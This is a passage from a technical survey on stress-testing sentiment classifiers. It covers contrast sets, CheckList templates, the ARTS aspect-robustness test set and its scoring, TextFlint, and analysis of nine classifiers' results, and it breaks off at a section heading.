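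Later experiments gave mixed support to training on edited text. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) studied a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Adding edited examples worked no better than adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and sometimes made the model less robust on difficult examples. For sentiment, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites by machine in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, and under some conditions these were better training data than handmade ones. *CORE* (2022) combined a search for related reviews with edits by GPT-3, an early large language model, and reported gains averaging 3.7 points on three datasets from outside the training domain. It suggests this happened because human editors fall into habits, while the machine's rewrites varied more.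 The benefit seems to depend on the variety of the edits as well as on reversing the label.

### Contrast sets and all-or-nothing scoring

The rewritten reviews came from crowdworkers, who may settle for the most obvious edit. Gardner and colleagues instead had researchers who knew the data well rewrite the same 488 test reviews and 100 validation reviews. Three of them spent about 70 hours, or seven minutes per review, including checks. They made the edits without seeing how a classifier responded, so that its weaknesses would not influence the test.

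They call an original and its edited versions a contrast set. One of their edits changes a viewer who was "extremely tolerant" and "felt quite sick by the end" into one who was "extremely amused" and "felt quite happy by the end". The edit doesn't change the viewer's mentions of the high hopes and the bad review in the newspaper.

BERT scored 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones. This 9.6-point drop is about twice the 4.9 points that Kaushik and colleagues' BERT lost on the crowdworkers' edits after training on 19,000 originals, although both teams used the same set-up. Expert editing seems to have made a harder test than the crowdworkers' editing did. The labels remained about as reliable, since researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on a sample of the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. The Build It Break It pairs were not checked in this way.

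Averaging accuracy over all the reviews hides whether the classifier got both members of a pair right. Contrast consistency gives credit for a set only when every answer in it is correct. For *N* sets it is

consistency = (number of sets with every answer correct) / *N*.

BERT's consistency on the film reviews was 77.8%. Consistency, like the Aspect Robustness Score that Xing and colleagues use for their generated sentences, counts a set as correct only if the classifier gets every item in it right. Such scores fall as sets get larger. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would get everything right in 81% of pairs but only 59% of sets of five, if its errors were independent.

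A consistency score therefore means little without the accuracy beside it, as *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) argues. The paper proposes measuring how often an equally accurate model would be less consistent. On another of Gardner and colleagues' datasets, which has questions about the timing of everyday events, a model's consistency was only 8.0%, but an equally accurate model would be less consistent in 95.2% of cases. The model was poor at the task, but its few correct answers came together in pairs.

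The film reviews show the opposite pattern. If a classifier is right on a share *a* of the originals and a share *b* of the edited versions, the share of pairs it gets fully right must lie between *a* + *b* − 1 and the smaller of *a* and *b*. For BERT, these limits are 78.0% and 84.2%. Its actual score of 77.8% is at the bottom of the range, allowing for rounding, so it almost never got both versions of a review wrong. Since there are only two labels and the edit always reverses the correct one, BERT must have given both versions the same label in about 22% of the pairs.

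By the 2017 contest's measure, that is a break rate of 22%, down from 73%. The drop cannot be credited to better classifiers alone, because the purpose of the edits had also changed.

Researchers have since used these tests on large language models and had the models write new ones. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a set of benchmarks based on the European Union's AI Act, includes the film-review contrast sets. It gives the model both the original and the edited review, so the task differs from classifying each review alone. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) had language models write new contrast sets and compared them with the 488 expert edits. Classifiers often scored higher on the versions by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini than on the original reviews, which suggests that these models had made the new verdicts too obvious.

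### CheckList and sentences built from templates

Ribeiro and colleagues took a more systematic approach with CheckList, which tests one ability at a time. A person writes a template with gaps, such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", and lists words for each gap. A program then produces every combination. Two negations, two verbs and three nouns would give 12 sentences, all with the same label. The researchers call such a set of simple labelled sentences a minimum functionality test.

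The CheckList paper applied its tests in November 2019 to commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers fine-tuned on film reviews. The example sentences are about airlines. The table gives the percentage of cases each classifier failed in the tests most relevant to distractors. The first row gives results for a test of single opinions, for comparison.

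| Test and example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear opinion: "I despised that aircraft" | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Past against present: "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Other people against the author: "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional" | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
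| Expectation overturned: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Positive phrase added: "You are extraordinary" | 12.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Negative phrase added: "You are lame" | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

BERT makes no mistakes on sentences with one clear opinion, so it can recognise ordinary praise and complaint. It fails on 38.8% of sentences that also contain somebody else's opinion. The one-opinion sentences provide the kind of control that the Build It Break It pairs lacked. The second opinion is therefore the likely cause of the errors, though the sentences with two opinions are also longer.

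A neutral answer counts as a failure in the tests of past opinions and other people's opinions. A service that weighed both opinions equally and answered "neutral" would fail every time, while one that guessed between "positive" and "negative" would fail half the time. Google and Amazon failed 62.4% and 68.0% of the tests on other people's opinions, which is worse than guessing.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' printed examples for these two tests, the opinion that decides the label always comes last. A classifier could get them right by using the last opinion in the sentence, without working out who holds it or when. The tests also need sentences such as "I like this airline now, although I used to hate it" to rule this out. In the overturned expectation, the last clause contains no opinion word, so the classifier has to connect "wasn't" with "awful". Four of the five classifiers failed on at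 least 84% of these sentences. RoBERTa failed on only 7.2%, although it was fine-tuned on the same data as BERT.

The last two rows are directional expectation tests on airline tweets, which a model fails if its sentiment score moves in the wrong direction by more than 0.1. When the researchers added an insult, Google's score became more positive in over a third of the tweets. One possible reason is averaging, since a mild insult after a furious complaint would make the average less negative, but Ribeiro and colleagues do not establish the cause. BERT's near-perfect results are less impressive than they look because its score is a probability, so a tweet that already scores above 0.9 cannot rise by more than 0.1 and therefore cannot fail when an insult is added.

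### How far the template results reach

Templates make the cause of a failure easier to find, and they prevent a lucky choice of words from hiding the failure. In a trial on a different task, recognising duplicate questions, 12 people had two hours to write tests without templates. Half of them worked from a list of abilities to test. The 12 wrote far fewer cases per test than people with templates, who averaged 198. Many of the 12 missed faults even when they tested the right ability, because their examples varied too little.

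However, hundreds of sentences from one template are still one kind of sentence. BERT got 38.8% of the word combinations wrong in the sentence patterns that Ribeiro and colleagues chose, but this figure does not estimate how often it misreads reviews that mention other people's opinions. With negation, BERT failed on 84.8% of the overturned expectations but was right on 91.5% of the film-review sentences that contained some form of negation. The results can differ this much because most negation in real reviews is easier to handle or does not affect the verdict.

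The scores for the commercial services are also out of date. Ribeiro and colleagues got similar results in April 2020. But by then they had spent about five hours with Microsoft's team, which implemented about 20 tests, found many previously unknown faults and planned to fix them.

Similar tests also exposed errors in later models. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and a large RoBERTa classifier trained on many sentiment tasks. Both scored above 90% on ordinary film-review sentences, but on one negation template DistilBERT scored 46.9% and RoBERTa 70.5%. They also did badly on some sentences in which the writer revised a negative opinion to a positive one, although they made few errors on another revision template.

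*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapted CheckList's categories to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two large language models since replaced by newer ones. On edits involving time, GPT-4o made 8 errors in 50 and Gemini made 13. With so few cases, each error rate is uncertain by at least 10 percentage points either way. The two models also mislabelled between 6% and 14% of the unedited texts, depending on the prompt. These error rates are well below those of the commercial services in 2019, but the sentences were different, so the comparison is rough. A later test called FLUKE isolates irrelevant sentiment words by inserting them into the text, which neither set of edits does.

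## How the Aspect Robustness Test Set is generated and scored

Xing and colleagues built the Aspect Robustness Test Set (ARTS) with a program that edits sentences by rule, then had people check and repair its output. By comparison, expert editors who rewrote film reviews by hand needed about seven minutes for each. ARTS contains the 2014 laptop and restaurant test instances and up to three edited versions of each. The REVTGT operation reverses the opinion on the target, REVNON reverses opinions on non-target aspects, and ADDDIFF adds opinions on aspects that the sentence didn't mention.

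### REVTGT: reversing the target's opinion

To reverse an opinion, the program has to locate the words that express it. The 2014 data give each aspect's polarity but don't mark the opinion words, so Xing and colleagues used later annotations by another team. In the burger sentence, the word marked for the burgers is "tasty".

The program looks up the word's antonyms in WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. It keeps only antonyms that would be the same part of speech in that sentence. If several remain, it gives priority to words that already occur in the reviews and then picks one at random. For example, "It's light and easy to transport" becomes "It's heavy and difficult to transport". The researchers decided against filtering the antonyms with GPT-2, an early language model that can score how natural a sentence is, because this method was only 38.4% accurate on a random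 sample.

If an opinion has no suitable antonym, which is especially common for long phrases, the program puts "not" in front of it if it is an adjective or verb, and otherwise negates the nearest verb. For example, it turns "The menu changes seasonally" into "The menu does not change seasonally".

Finally, the program adjusts the conjunctions. It uses "and" between two opinions of the same polarity and "but" between opposite ones, so "The food is good, and the decor is nice" becomes "The food is good, but the decor is nasty". This makes the new sentence more natural, but it now differs from the original in two places, and a classifier could use the "but" as a hint that the two opinions disagree.

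### REVNON: turning the other opinions against the target

REVNON leaves the target's opinion unchanged and reverses each non-target opinion that agrees with it, using the same method as REVTGT. If a non-target opinion already opposes the target's, REVNON strengthens it with an adverb such as "very" or "extremely", chosen at random from a list.

Xing and colleagues give the example "It has great food and a reasonable price, but the service is poor", with the food as the target. The sentiment about the price matches the sentiment about the food, so the program changes "reasonable" to "unreasonable". The sentiment about the service is already the opposite, so the program changes "poor" to "extremely poor". It also swaps the conjunctions, which gives "It has great food but an unreasonable price, and the service is extremely poor". The correct answer for the food is still positive.

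If every other opinion already opposes the target, REVNON only adds adverbs. The original sentence was already a test of distraction, and the new one is a slightly stronger version. The adverbs are chosen at random, which can produce odd English. *Enhancing the Aspect Robustness Score of the HAABSA++ Model Using Adversarial Training*, by Agha, Frasincar and colleagues, applies the same operations to restaurant reviews from the 2015 and 2016 SemEval competitions. One of its examples reads "Decor needs to be upgraded but the food is greatly amazing!"

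### ADDDIFF: adding opposing opinions

ADDDIFF takes its distractors from other reviews. The program uses a parser to work out each sentence's grammatical structure, then extracts the phrase around each opinion word in the dataset. This produces a stock of short opinions labelled by polarity, such as "desserts are out of this world" and "tables are uncomfortably close". The program then randomly picks one to three opinions that are about aspects the test sentence doesn't mention and that differ in polarity from the target, and appends them to the sentence.

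In one example, the original sentence praises the food and the beer, and the new version adds that "management is less than accommodating, music is too heavy, and service is severely slow". Xing and colleagues wanted sentences with more aspects because the 2014 test sentences have only about two on average, and real reviews can have more.

ADDDIFF always puts the distractors at the end, so a classifier could do well on it by giving less weight to the end of the sentence. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2023) used their own version to make training data in *Towards Robust Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis through Non-counterfactual Augmentations*. They avoided this problem by putting the new opinions before the original sentence half of the time and after it the other half.

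### One sentence through all three operations

*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) includes the three operations in a general toolkit for testing language-processing programs. Its documentation shows each operation applied to the same restaurant sentence, with the spicy tuna roll as the target.

| Operation | Result | Correct answer for the tuna roll |
|---|---|---|
| None | "BEST spicy tuna roll, great asian salad." | Positive |
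| RevTgt | "BAD spicy tuna roll, great asian salad." | Negative |
| RevNon | "BEST spicy tuna roll, not great asian salad." | Positive |
| AddDiff | The original, then "but this small place is packed", a complaint about draughty seating, and "bad service" | Positive |

The edits differ in strength. "Bad" is a clear complaint and "not great" is a mild one, so the RevNon sentence contains a weaker distractor than the AddDiff sentence, which has three complaints. A classifier that passes RevNon but fails AddDiff may simply be responding to the amount of negative wording.

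### What the test set contains

Of the three operations, only ADDDIFF works on every instance. The table shows how many instances Xing and colleagues obtained from each operation.

| | Laptops | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 638 | 1,120 |
| REVTGT | 466 | 846 |
| REVNON | 135 | 444 |
| ADDDIFF | 638 | 1,120 |
| Total | 1,877 | 3,530 |

REVTGT requires marked opinion words for the target. REVNON also requires another aspect that can be edited separately. In "great food and service", for example, reversing "great" for the service would also reverse it for the food. From the 846 restaurant instances with marked opinion words, Xing and colleagues removed 263 with only one aspect, 132 in which the target shared opinion words with another aspect, and 7 in which all the other aspects were neutral, which left the 444. The equivalent removals for laptops were 224, 102 and 4.

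These exclusions apply only to REVNON, so REVTGT still includes the single-aspect sentences, which make up 48% of the set on laptops and 31% on restaurants. These sentences have no other aspect to distract a classifier, so a classifier that gets one wrong has missed the new opinion or misread the sentence. The REVTGT score therefore partly measures how well a classifier handles antonyms and negation.

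In the laptop test set, the share of instances with at least one non-target aspect whose sentiment opposes the target's rises from 16% in the original to 59% in ARTS. In the restaurant set, it rises from 20% to 67%. All non-target aspects oppose the target in 38% of laptop instances and 42% of restaurant instances, up from 9% and 11% in the original sets. ARTS sentences are also about four words longer on average.

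The mix of labels also differs between ARTS and the original test set. On restaurant reviews, a program that always answered "positive" would be 65% accurate on the original test set and 55% accurate on ARTS. This drop is much smaller than the one on naturally conflicting sentences, so differences in the labels explain less of any fall in accuracy on ARTS.

### Human checks and repairs

Two native speakers judged whether each sentence was fluent and whether the aspects had the intended polarity. Xing and colleagues settled the disagreements, then asked the judges to repair each rejected sentence with the smallest possible edit. The test set includes the repaired sentences.

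| | Laptops | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as fluent | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Judges agreed on fluency | 91.1% | 92.7% |
| Accepted for polarity | 93.9% | 95.2% |
| Judges agreed on polarity | 94.1% | 95.6% |

The acceptance rates somewhat overstate the program's performance because they include the original reviews as well as the edited sentences. The accepted and repaired sentences add up to 1,877 for laptops and 3,530 for restaurants, which are the totals with the originals included. If the judges accepted all the originals, they accepted the fluency of about 88% of the edited laptop sentences and the polarity of about 91%. For restaurants, the figures are 89% and 93%.

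The agreement rates are also less impressive than they look. Two judges who each accepted 92% of the sentences at random would agree about 85% of the time, because both would accept nearly every sentence.

For REVTGT, the judges decided whether the target's sentiment had been reversed, and for ADDDIFF, whether it had stayed the same. Both questions reveal the expected answer, which may bias the judges. For example, a judge who knows that a sentence is supposed to be negative may accept a doubtful case that they would otherwise have labelled neutral. A stricter check would show new readers only the edited sentence and the target, and ask them for the polarity.

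### Errors in the generated sentences

Xing and colleagues examined the sentences that needed repair. The most common fault was a wrong antonym, at about 2%. In one case, the program replaced "light" with "dark" in a description of a laptop's weight. The part-of-speech filter cannot prevent this, because "light" is an adjective whether it describes weight or colour. Ungrammatical negation accounted for another 1.1%.

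Some awkward sentences got through the checks. Liu and colleagues print one ARTS sentence that, even after manual revision, follows a complaint about slow 3D rendering with "keyboard is a love, battery life is amazing and quality is a superlative". Another of their examples, "3d rendering not slows it down considerably", has a positive gold label, but a RoBERTa classifier labeled it negative. The classifier may have missed the "not", or the broken grammar may have caused the error, and we can't tell which from this sentence. A fluent version, "3D rendering does not slow it down", would be a fairer test.

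A fluent sentence can also have a doubtful label. If the original sentence counts as praise, the rule labels "The menu does not change seasonally" as a complaint. But a diner who likes to order the same dish all year may be pleased, and another reader may take it as a plain fact. Adding "not" reverses the truth of a statement, but it doesn't always reverse the opinion. For instance, "not terrible" is weaker praise than "excellent".

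The program cannot reverse opinions that depend on ordinary knowledge. The phrase "a 2-hour wait", for example, contains no negative word and has no useful antonym. Xing and colleagues report that such cases make up between 1.4% and 6.6% of instances, and they could not apply REVTGT or REVNON to them. The reversal tests therefore favour opinions stated in explicit words, which are probably easier to interpret.

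### Neutral targets

A neutral opinion has no opposite, so it is unclear what REVTGT should do with one. Xing and colleagues describe reversal only for positive and negative opinions. However, the label counts show that neutral targets did go through REVTGT or REVNON. ARTS has 407 neutral laptop instances. The original test set supplies 169 of them and ADDDIFF, which keeps the label, supplies another 169, so the remaining 69 must come from the other two operations. The same calculation for restaurants leaves 81 instances.

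The published code of TextFlint, on which three of the ARTS researchers also worked, reverses a target's opinion words even when the target is neutral, and keeps the label neutral. This makes it a different test, in which the classifier should not change its answer. The test is reasonable when the words state a fact. But if a reviewer called the food "average" and the edited sentence calls it "not average", the opinion may no longer be neutral.

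RevNon has a related problem, since a positive or negative opinion never agrees with a neutral target. The TextFlint code therefore strengthens all the other opinions and reverses none. ADDDIFF can still add praise or complaints to a sentence with a neutral target, and the correct answer remains neutral. This is a useful distractor test, but it relies on the neutral label, which is the least dependable of the three.

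### The Aspect Robustness Score

The Aspect Robustness Score (ARS) applies the all-or-nothing scoring of contrast sets to groups made up of an original instance and all its edited versions. For *N* original instances, it is

ARS = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ₀ × *c*ᵢ₁ × … × *c*ᵢₖ).

Here *c*ᵢ₀ is 1 if the classifier is right on original *i* and 0 if it is wrong, and *c*ᵢ₁ to *c*ᵢₖ are defined the same way for its *k* edited versions. One wrong answer makes the product zero. *N* is 638 for laptops and 1,120 for restaurants.

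Even a classifier that distractors never affect would score well below its accuracy. If it is right 90% of the time on both original and edited reviews, and its errors are independent, it classifies all four reviews in a group correctly with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Someone who compared this score with its 90% accuracy on the original reviews might wrongly attribute the 24-point drop to the edits.

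Many groups have fewer than four instances because the program could not apply every operation to every sentence. Only sentences that qualify for REVTGT can qualify for REVNON, so the instance counts give the size of every group.

| Instances in the group | Laptop groups | Restaurant groups | Chance of passing at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and ADDDIFF | 172 | 274 | 81% |
| Original, ADDDIFF and REVTGT | 331 | 402 | 73% |
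| Original and all three | 135 | 444 | 66% |

With this mix of groups, the imaginary classifier would have an ARS of 74% on laptops and 72% on restaurants. Smaller groups are easier to pass even if their sentences are no easier to classify. Groups of two also have no sentence that reverses the opinion about the target, because the target has no marked opinion words. A program that always gives the same answer can therefore pass a group of two whenever that answer matches the label.

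Neutral targets make this worse. If ARTS keeps them neutral after reversal, as TextFlint does, a program that always answered "neutral" would pass every group with a neutral target. Its ARS on laptops would be 169 out of 638, or 26.5%, which is higher than the scores of seven of the nine trained classifiers in the ARTS study. Its accuracy on individual laptop instances would be lower, at 21.7%, because neutral targets tend to have fewer edited versions.

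### Two effects in one number

Xing and colleagues report the drop from accuracy on the original reviews to ARS on the new ones. This drop reflects both any additional errors the classifier makes on the edited sentences and the ARS requirement that it get several answers right at once.

Their best classifier, the BERT network with extra training on reviews, had an accuracy of 78.5% on the original laptop instances and an ARS of 53.3%, a fall of 25 points. Liu and colleagues calculated from the published scores that its ordinary accuracy on all 1,877 ARTS instances, including the originals, was 73.4%. Its accuracy on the edited instances alone works out at about 71%, 8 points lower than on the originals. So most of the 25-point fall comes from the change of scoring rule.

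If the edits had left the classifier's laptop accuracy at 78.5% on every kind of instance, and its errors had been independent, its laptop ARS would have been about 50%, slightly below its actual score. The same calculation for restaurants gives 64%, compared with an actual score of 59%.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A classifier that gets a sentence wrong because of an unusual phrase will often get every version of it wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer groups and raises the ARS. On REVTGT, a classifier that ignores the opinion words gives the same answer to two sentences with different labels, so it must get at least one wrong, which spreads the errors over more groups and lowers the ARS. The independent case is therefore a rough reference point, and the actual score can be higher or lower.

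ARS is a strict measure of how often a classifier handles a sentence correctly in every version tested. To measure how much an edit lowers accuracy, it is better to compare accuracy on the same source instances before and after that edit. Xing and colleagues also report these accuracies separately for REVTGT, REVNON and ADDDIFF.

### The TextFlint versions

TextFlint, by Gui and colleagues, offers 80 ways of editing text, 60 of them designed for particular tasks, so users can generate new test sets instead of downloading a fixed one. Besides the three aspect operations, it has an edit for whole reviews that inserts a summary of the film being reviewed. Users can also combine edits and add the edited sentences to a classifier's training data.

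TextFlint's rules for reversing an opinion are simpler than those of ARTS. According to its code, it first deletes the negation if there is one, so "not good" becomes "good". Otherwise, it picks a random WordNet antonym of the right part of speech, with no preference for words already in the reviews. If it finds no antonym, or if the opinion is longer than one word, it puts "not" directly in front. It does not search for a verb to negate, which makes phrases like "not slows" more likely.

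For AddDiff, TextFlint takes its distractors from the training reviews. Each distractor is the shortest phrase that contains an aspect and all its opinion words but no other aspect, which is why some are fragments such as "bad service". A classifier fine-tuned on the same reviews may therefore have already seen the exact distractor, along with a label for its aspect.

The most serious difference concerns sentences in which the target shares an opinion word with another aspect. ARTS excludes these sentences from REVNON, but the TextFlint code has no such filter. Given "great food and service" with the food as the target, the code would reverse "great" for the service but leave the food labelled positive. A classifier that correctly judged the food negative would then be marked wrong.

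The published counts suggest that this affected the toolkit's own results. Gui and colleagues started with 847 restaurant instances that had clear opinion words and obtained 582 for RevNon. Removing only the single-aspect sentences from the ARTS total would leave 583, while also removing the shared-word and all-neutral sentences leaves 444. So up to 132 of the 582 instances (23%) may have a wrong gold label. Such errors could help explain why a BERT classifier's accuracy after RevNon is 57% in the TextFlint results and 83% in ARTS.

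The same code has a less harmful fault in the labels of non-target aspects. It swaps positive and negative for all of them, including those whose opinions it has only strengthened. This doesn't affect a test that scores only the target, but training on all the labels would teach a classifier some wrong answers.

TextFlint has less human checking than ARTS because nobody can inspect sentences that users have not yet generated. For each kind of edit, three crowdworkers rated 100 pairs of original and edited texts from 1 to 5 for plausibility and grammar. They did not check the labels, so a fluent sentence with the wrong label could get the highest scores.

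Gui and colleagues report accuracy and macro F1 separately for each operation and do not use ARS. They apply all three operations only to instances with clear opinion words, whereas ARTS applies ADDDIFF to every instance. The scores for the two test sets are therefore not interchangeable, even for operations with the same name.

Other researchers have applied the original method to new data. Agha and colleagues expanded the SemEval test sets from 559 to 1,725 instances for 2015 and from 623 to 1,868 for 2016. RevNon produced only 165 and 168 of these, partly because sentences with a single aspect were the most common kind. In *Aspect-specific Context Modeling for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used the operations for a related task, in which a program must pick out the words that express the opinion on the target. They generated 1,002 laptop sentences and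 2,009 restaurant sentences. This task is a more direct check than a polarity label, because a program that answers "crispy" when asked about the burgers has plainly used the wrong word.

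## What the generated tests found in nine trained classifiers

Xing and colleagues ran nine neural classifiers on ARTS. Eight came from papers dated 2016 to 2019, and the ninth is a version of BERT that the researchers trained without the target. All nine were trained on the 2014 reviews, and each classified the same sentences with and without each edit, so the comparison is much better controlled than one between mixed reviews and other reviews. The scores are useful for showing what faults ordinary training can leave in a network, but the classifiers are too old for the scores to be useful in judging current systems.

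Five of the nine classifiers do not use BERT. TD-LSTM and MemNet are the target-aware networks that also appeared in the MAMS comparison. AttLSTM is an LSTM that uses the target to weight the words, GatedCNN uses the target to filter short phrases, and GCN passes information along the grammatical links between words. The other four are BERT, BERT-PT (BERT with extra training on reviews), CapsBERT (BERT with extra layers designed by Jiang and colleagues) and BERT-Sent (BERT without the target).

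The table gives percentages for five of the nine classifiers. In the last three columns, the first number is accuracy on the original sentences that the operation could edit, and the second is accuracy on the edited versions.

| Reviews | Classifier | Original accuracy | ARS | REVTGT | REVNON | ADDDIFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | TD-LSTM | 68.0 | 22.6 | 73.4 → 29.8 | 83.7 → 77.0 | 68.0 → 60.7 |
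| Laptops | BERT-Sent | 73.0 | 17.4 | 78.8 → 59.4 | 88.1 → 42.2 | 73.0 → 34.6 |
| Laptops | CapsBERT | 77.1 | 25.9 | 80.7 → 57.7 | 88.9 → 49.6 | 77.1 → 45.1 |
| Laptops | BERT | 77.6 | 50.9 | 83.0 → 65.0 | 93.3 → 71.9 | 77.6 → 71.0 |
| Laptops | BERT-PT | 78.5 | 53.3 | 82.4 → 60.1 | 93.3 → 83.7 | 78.5 → 75.7 |
| Restaurants | TD-LSTM | 78.1 | 30.2 | 85.3 → 35.0 | 88.5 → 75.7 | 78.1 → 70.2 |
| Restaurants | BERT-Sent | 80.6 | 10.9 | 89.6 → 44.8 | 89.9 → 57.2 | 80.6 → 30.9 |
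| Restaurants | CapsBERT | 83.5 | 55.4 | 89.5 → 71.9 | 91.0 → 74.5 | 83.5 → 77.9 |
| Restaurants | BERT | 83.0 | 54.8 | 90.1 → 63.0 | 91.4 → 83.3 | 83.0 → 79.2 |
| Restaurants | BERT-PT | 86.7 | 59.3 | 92.2 → 72.8 | 92.6 → 81.8 | 86.7 → 80.3 |

The size of an effect is the difference between the two numbers in a cell. The paper's abstract instead reports a drop of up to 69.73%, which is the gap between BERT-Sent's accuracy on the original restaurant reviews and its ARS. That figure combines the effects of the edits and of all-or-nothing scoring, and it comes from the only classifier that could not have passed.

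BERT-PT's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 83.7% on the laptop sentences that REVNON edited. This is still higher than its 78.5% on the whole original test set because REVNON only works on sentences with clearly worded opinions, which were easier for BERT-PT even before the edit.

### BERT-Sent as a reference for ignoring the target

BERT-Sent can only predict the sentiment of the whole sentence. A target-aware classifier that has learned to ignore its target should therefore score like BERT-Sent, well on the original reviews and badly on ARTS.

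On the original reviews, BERT-Sent, which does not receive the target, beats all five of the networks without BERT on both test sets, although those networks do receive it. Ordinary BERT is only 4.6 points ahead of BERT-Sent on laptops and 2.4 on restaurants. After ADDDIFF, BERT's lead grows to 36 points on laptops and 48 on restaurants. This is an imperfect measure of what the target contributes, because the researchers trained BERT-Sent with their own settings and used the published code for BERT, but different settings are unlikely to account for a gap of that size.

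REVTGT is much worse at revealing that BERT-Sent isn't given the target. On laptops, BERT-Sent gets 277 of the 466 reversed sentences right (59%), and BERT-PT gets 280. In 326 of the 466 (70%), the target is the only aspect or shares its opinion words with another aspect, so the sentence's new overall sentiment will usually match the new sentiment toward the target. For restaurants, that share is 47%, and BERT-Sent's accuracy is 45%. Its accuracy in both domains is roughly what one would expect from a classifier that judges the overall sentiment of sentences fairly well.

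A classifier that ignores its target should therefore do moderately well on REVTGT and very badly on REVNON and ADDDIFF. Its wrong answers may still be sensible. For example, "neutral" is a fair summary of "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries", and is wrong only because the question was about the burgers.

### CapsBERT on laptop reviews

CapsBERT's laptop results fit this pattern closely. Its accuracy falls by 39 points on REVNON and 32 on ADDDIFF, compared with 46 and 38 for BERT-Sent and 21 and 7 for BERT. After REVTGT it scores 57.7%, within two points of BERT-Sent. On restaurants, CapsBERT loses 16 points on REVNON and 6 on ADDDIFF, which is much closer to BERT's losses. The same design therefore seems to use the target in restaurant reviews but largely ignore it in laptop reviews, a problem that its ordinary laptop accuracy of 77.1% does not reveal.

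Xing and colleagues blame capsule-guided routing, a component they say its designers built by hand for restaurant reviews. According to Jiang and colleagues, CapsBERT gives each word a target weight for how well it matches the target and sentiment weights for how well it matches each polarity. The sentiment weights start from averages of known sentiment words.

This explanation may be compatible with the classifier ignoring the target. If the target weights have little effect on laptop reviews, the sentiment weights will pick up praise and complaints from the whole sentence. If the routing had failed to recognise laptop opinions, accuracy on the original laptop reviews should have suffered too, but it is only half a point below BERT's. Jiang and colleagues also built a version without guided routing, which scored 1.3 points lower on the original restaurant reviews. Running that version on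 the laptop half of ARTS would show whether the routing is responsible.

Even a close match with BERT-Sent is indirect evidence that a classifier ignores the target, because a classifier that uses the target could make similar errors by choosing the wrong opinion word for it. A more direct check is to give the classifier the same sentence with two different targets and see whether its answer ever changes. Another is to delete the target at test time, as Xu and colleagues did with their BERT classifier.

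### Why reversing the target does the most damage

REVTGT lowers the accuracy of the nine classifiers by an average of 34 points on laptops and 42 on restaurants. REVNON and ADDDIFF each lower it by 16 to 18 points. The drop under REVTGT is much larger for the five classifiers without BERT, which lose an average of 45 points on laptops and 54 on restaurants, than for the four with BERT, which lose 21 and 27.

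After the reversal, the five older networks are right on only 23% to 36% of the sentences, far below even odds, though each was right on more than 70% of the same sentences before. There are at least three possible causes: the networks may tend to answer "positive", fail to detect the reversed words, or follow the other opinions in the sentence, which the edit left unchanged.

A lean towards "positive" would lower a classifier's score on REVTGT, where the correct answer is positive only if the target was originally negative. The original test sets have just 128 negative targets for laptops and 196 for restaurants, so a program that always answered "positive" would score at most 27% on laptops and 23% on restaurants. GatedCNN scored 24% and 23%.

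But the training data's lean toward positive labels is a weak explanation for the laptop results. According to the label counts in *Exploiting Position Bias for Robust Aspect Sentiment Classification* (Ma, Zhang and Song, 2021), 43% of the laptop training instances are positive and 37% are negative, so training on them should give a network little bias toward "positive". The explanation is more plausible for restaurants, where the shares are 61% and 23%.

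Gui and colleagues ran TextFlint's version of the test on restaurant reviews, and their scores also show that the seven networks without BERT didn't always answer "positive". Doing so would give a macro F1 of at most 12.5 on the reversed sentences. These networks scored between 17.8 and 25.0, so they must have given some correct negative or neutral answers.

The older networks score so low on laptops that they may not have responded to the reversal at all. After REVTGT, a network that repeated its old answer would be correct only where it had originally given the opposite polarity by mistake, or where a neutral target stayed neutral. TD-LSTM could score up to 41% on laptops this way, and it scored 30%. The other four also score below their limits on laptops. On restaurants, TD-LSTM and GCN score above their limits, so they must have changed their answers on at least a tenth of the sentences.

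These networks do change their answers in other tests. AttLSTM loses 28 points on laptops when ADDDIFF appends new clauses, so it responds to at least some new opinions. One difference is that ADDDIFF copies its clauses from real reviews, while REVTGT inserts "not" or an antonym from a dictionary. A small network trained on two or three thousand examples may have seen few of those antonyms, and may have learned that "not" seldom matters. This would fit what Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal found for negation in ordinary text. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) also reports that a sentiment model often failed to reverse its answer when a negation was added, apparently because phrases like "not good" still contain a positive word.

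The third explanation, that the classifier follows the other opinions in the sentence, cannot account for all the errors. Only 242 of the 466 laptop sentences have a second labelled aspect. GatedCNN got 354 of the 466 wrong, so at least 112 of its errors were on sentences without one. The same subtraction gives at least 85 for TD-LSTM. The true numbers could be much higher.

So the published scores show that distraction doesn't explain all of the older networks' errors. At least on laptop reviews, the scores fit a failure to register the reversed words better than a lean towards "positive". Measuring how much each cause contributes would require sorting the errors by label, by number of aspects and by whether the program used an antonym or "not". The paper doesn't do this, but the researchers have posted the test sets, the trained models and their outputs in a public repository, *ARTS TestSet*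 (Xing, Jin and colleagues, 2020), so others could do it.

BERT and BERT-PT still lose 18 to 27 points on REVTGT. The explanations for these losses are harder to tell apart, because either model could have made all its errors on sentences with a second aspect.

### Passing REVNON for the wrong reason

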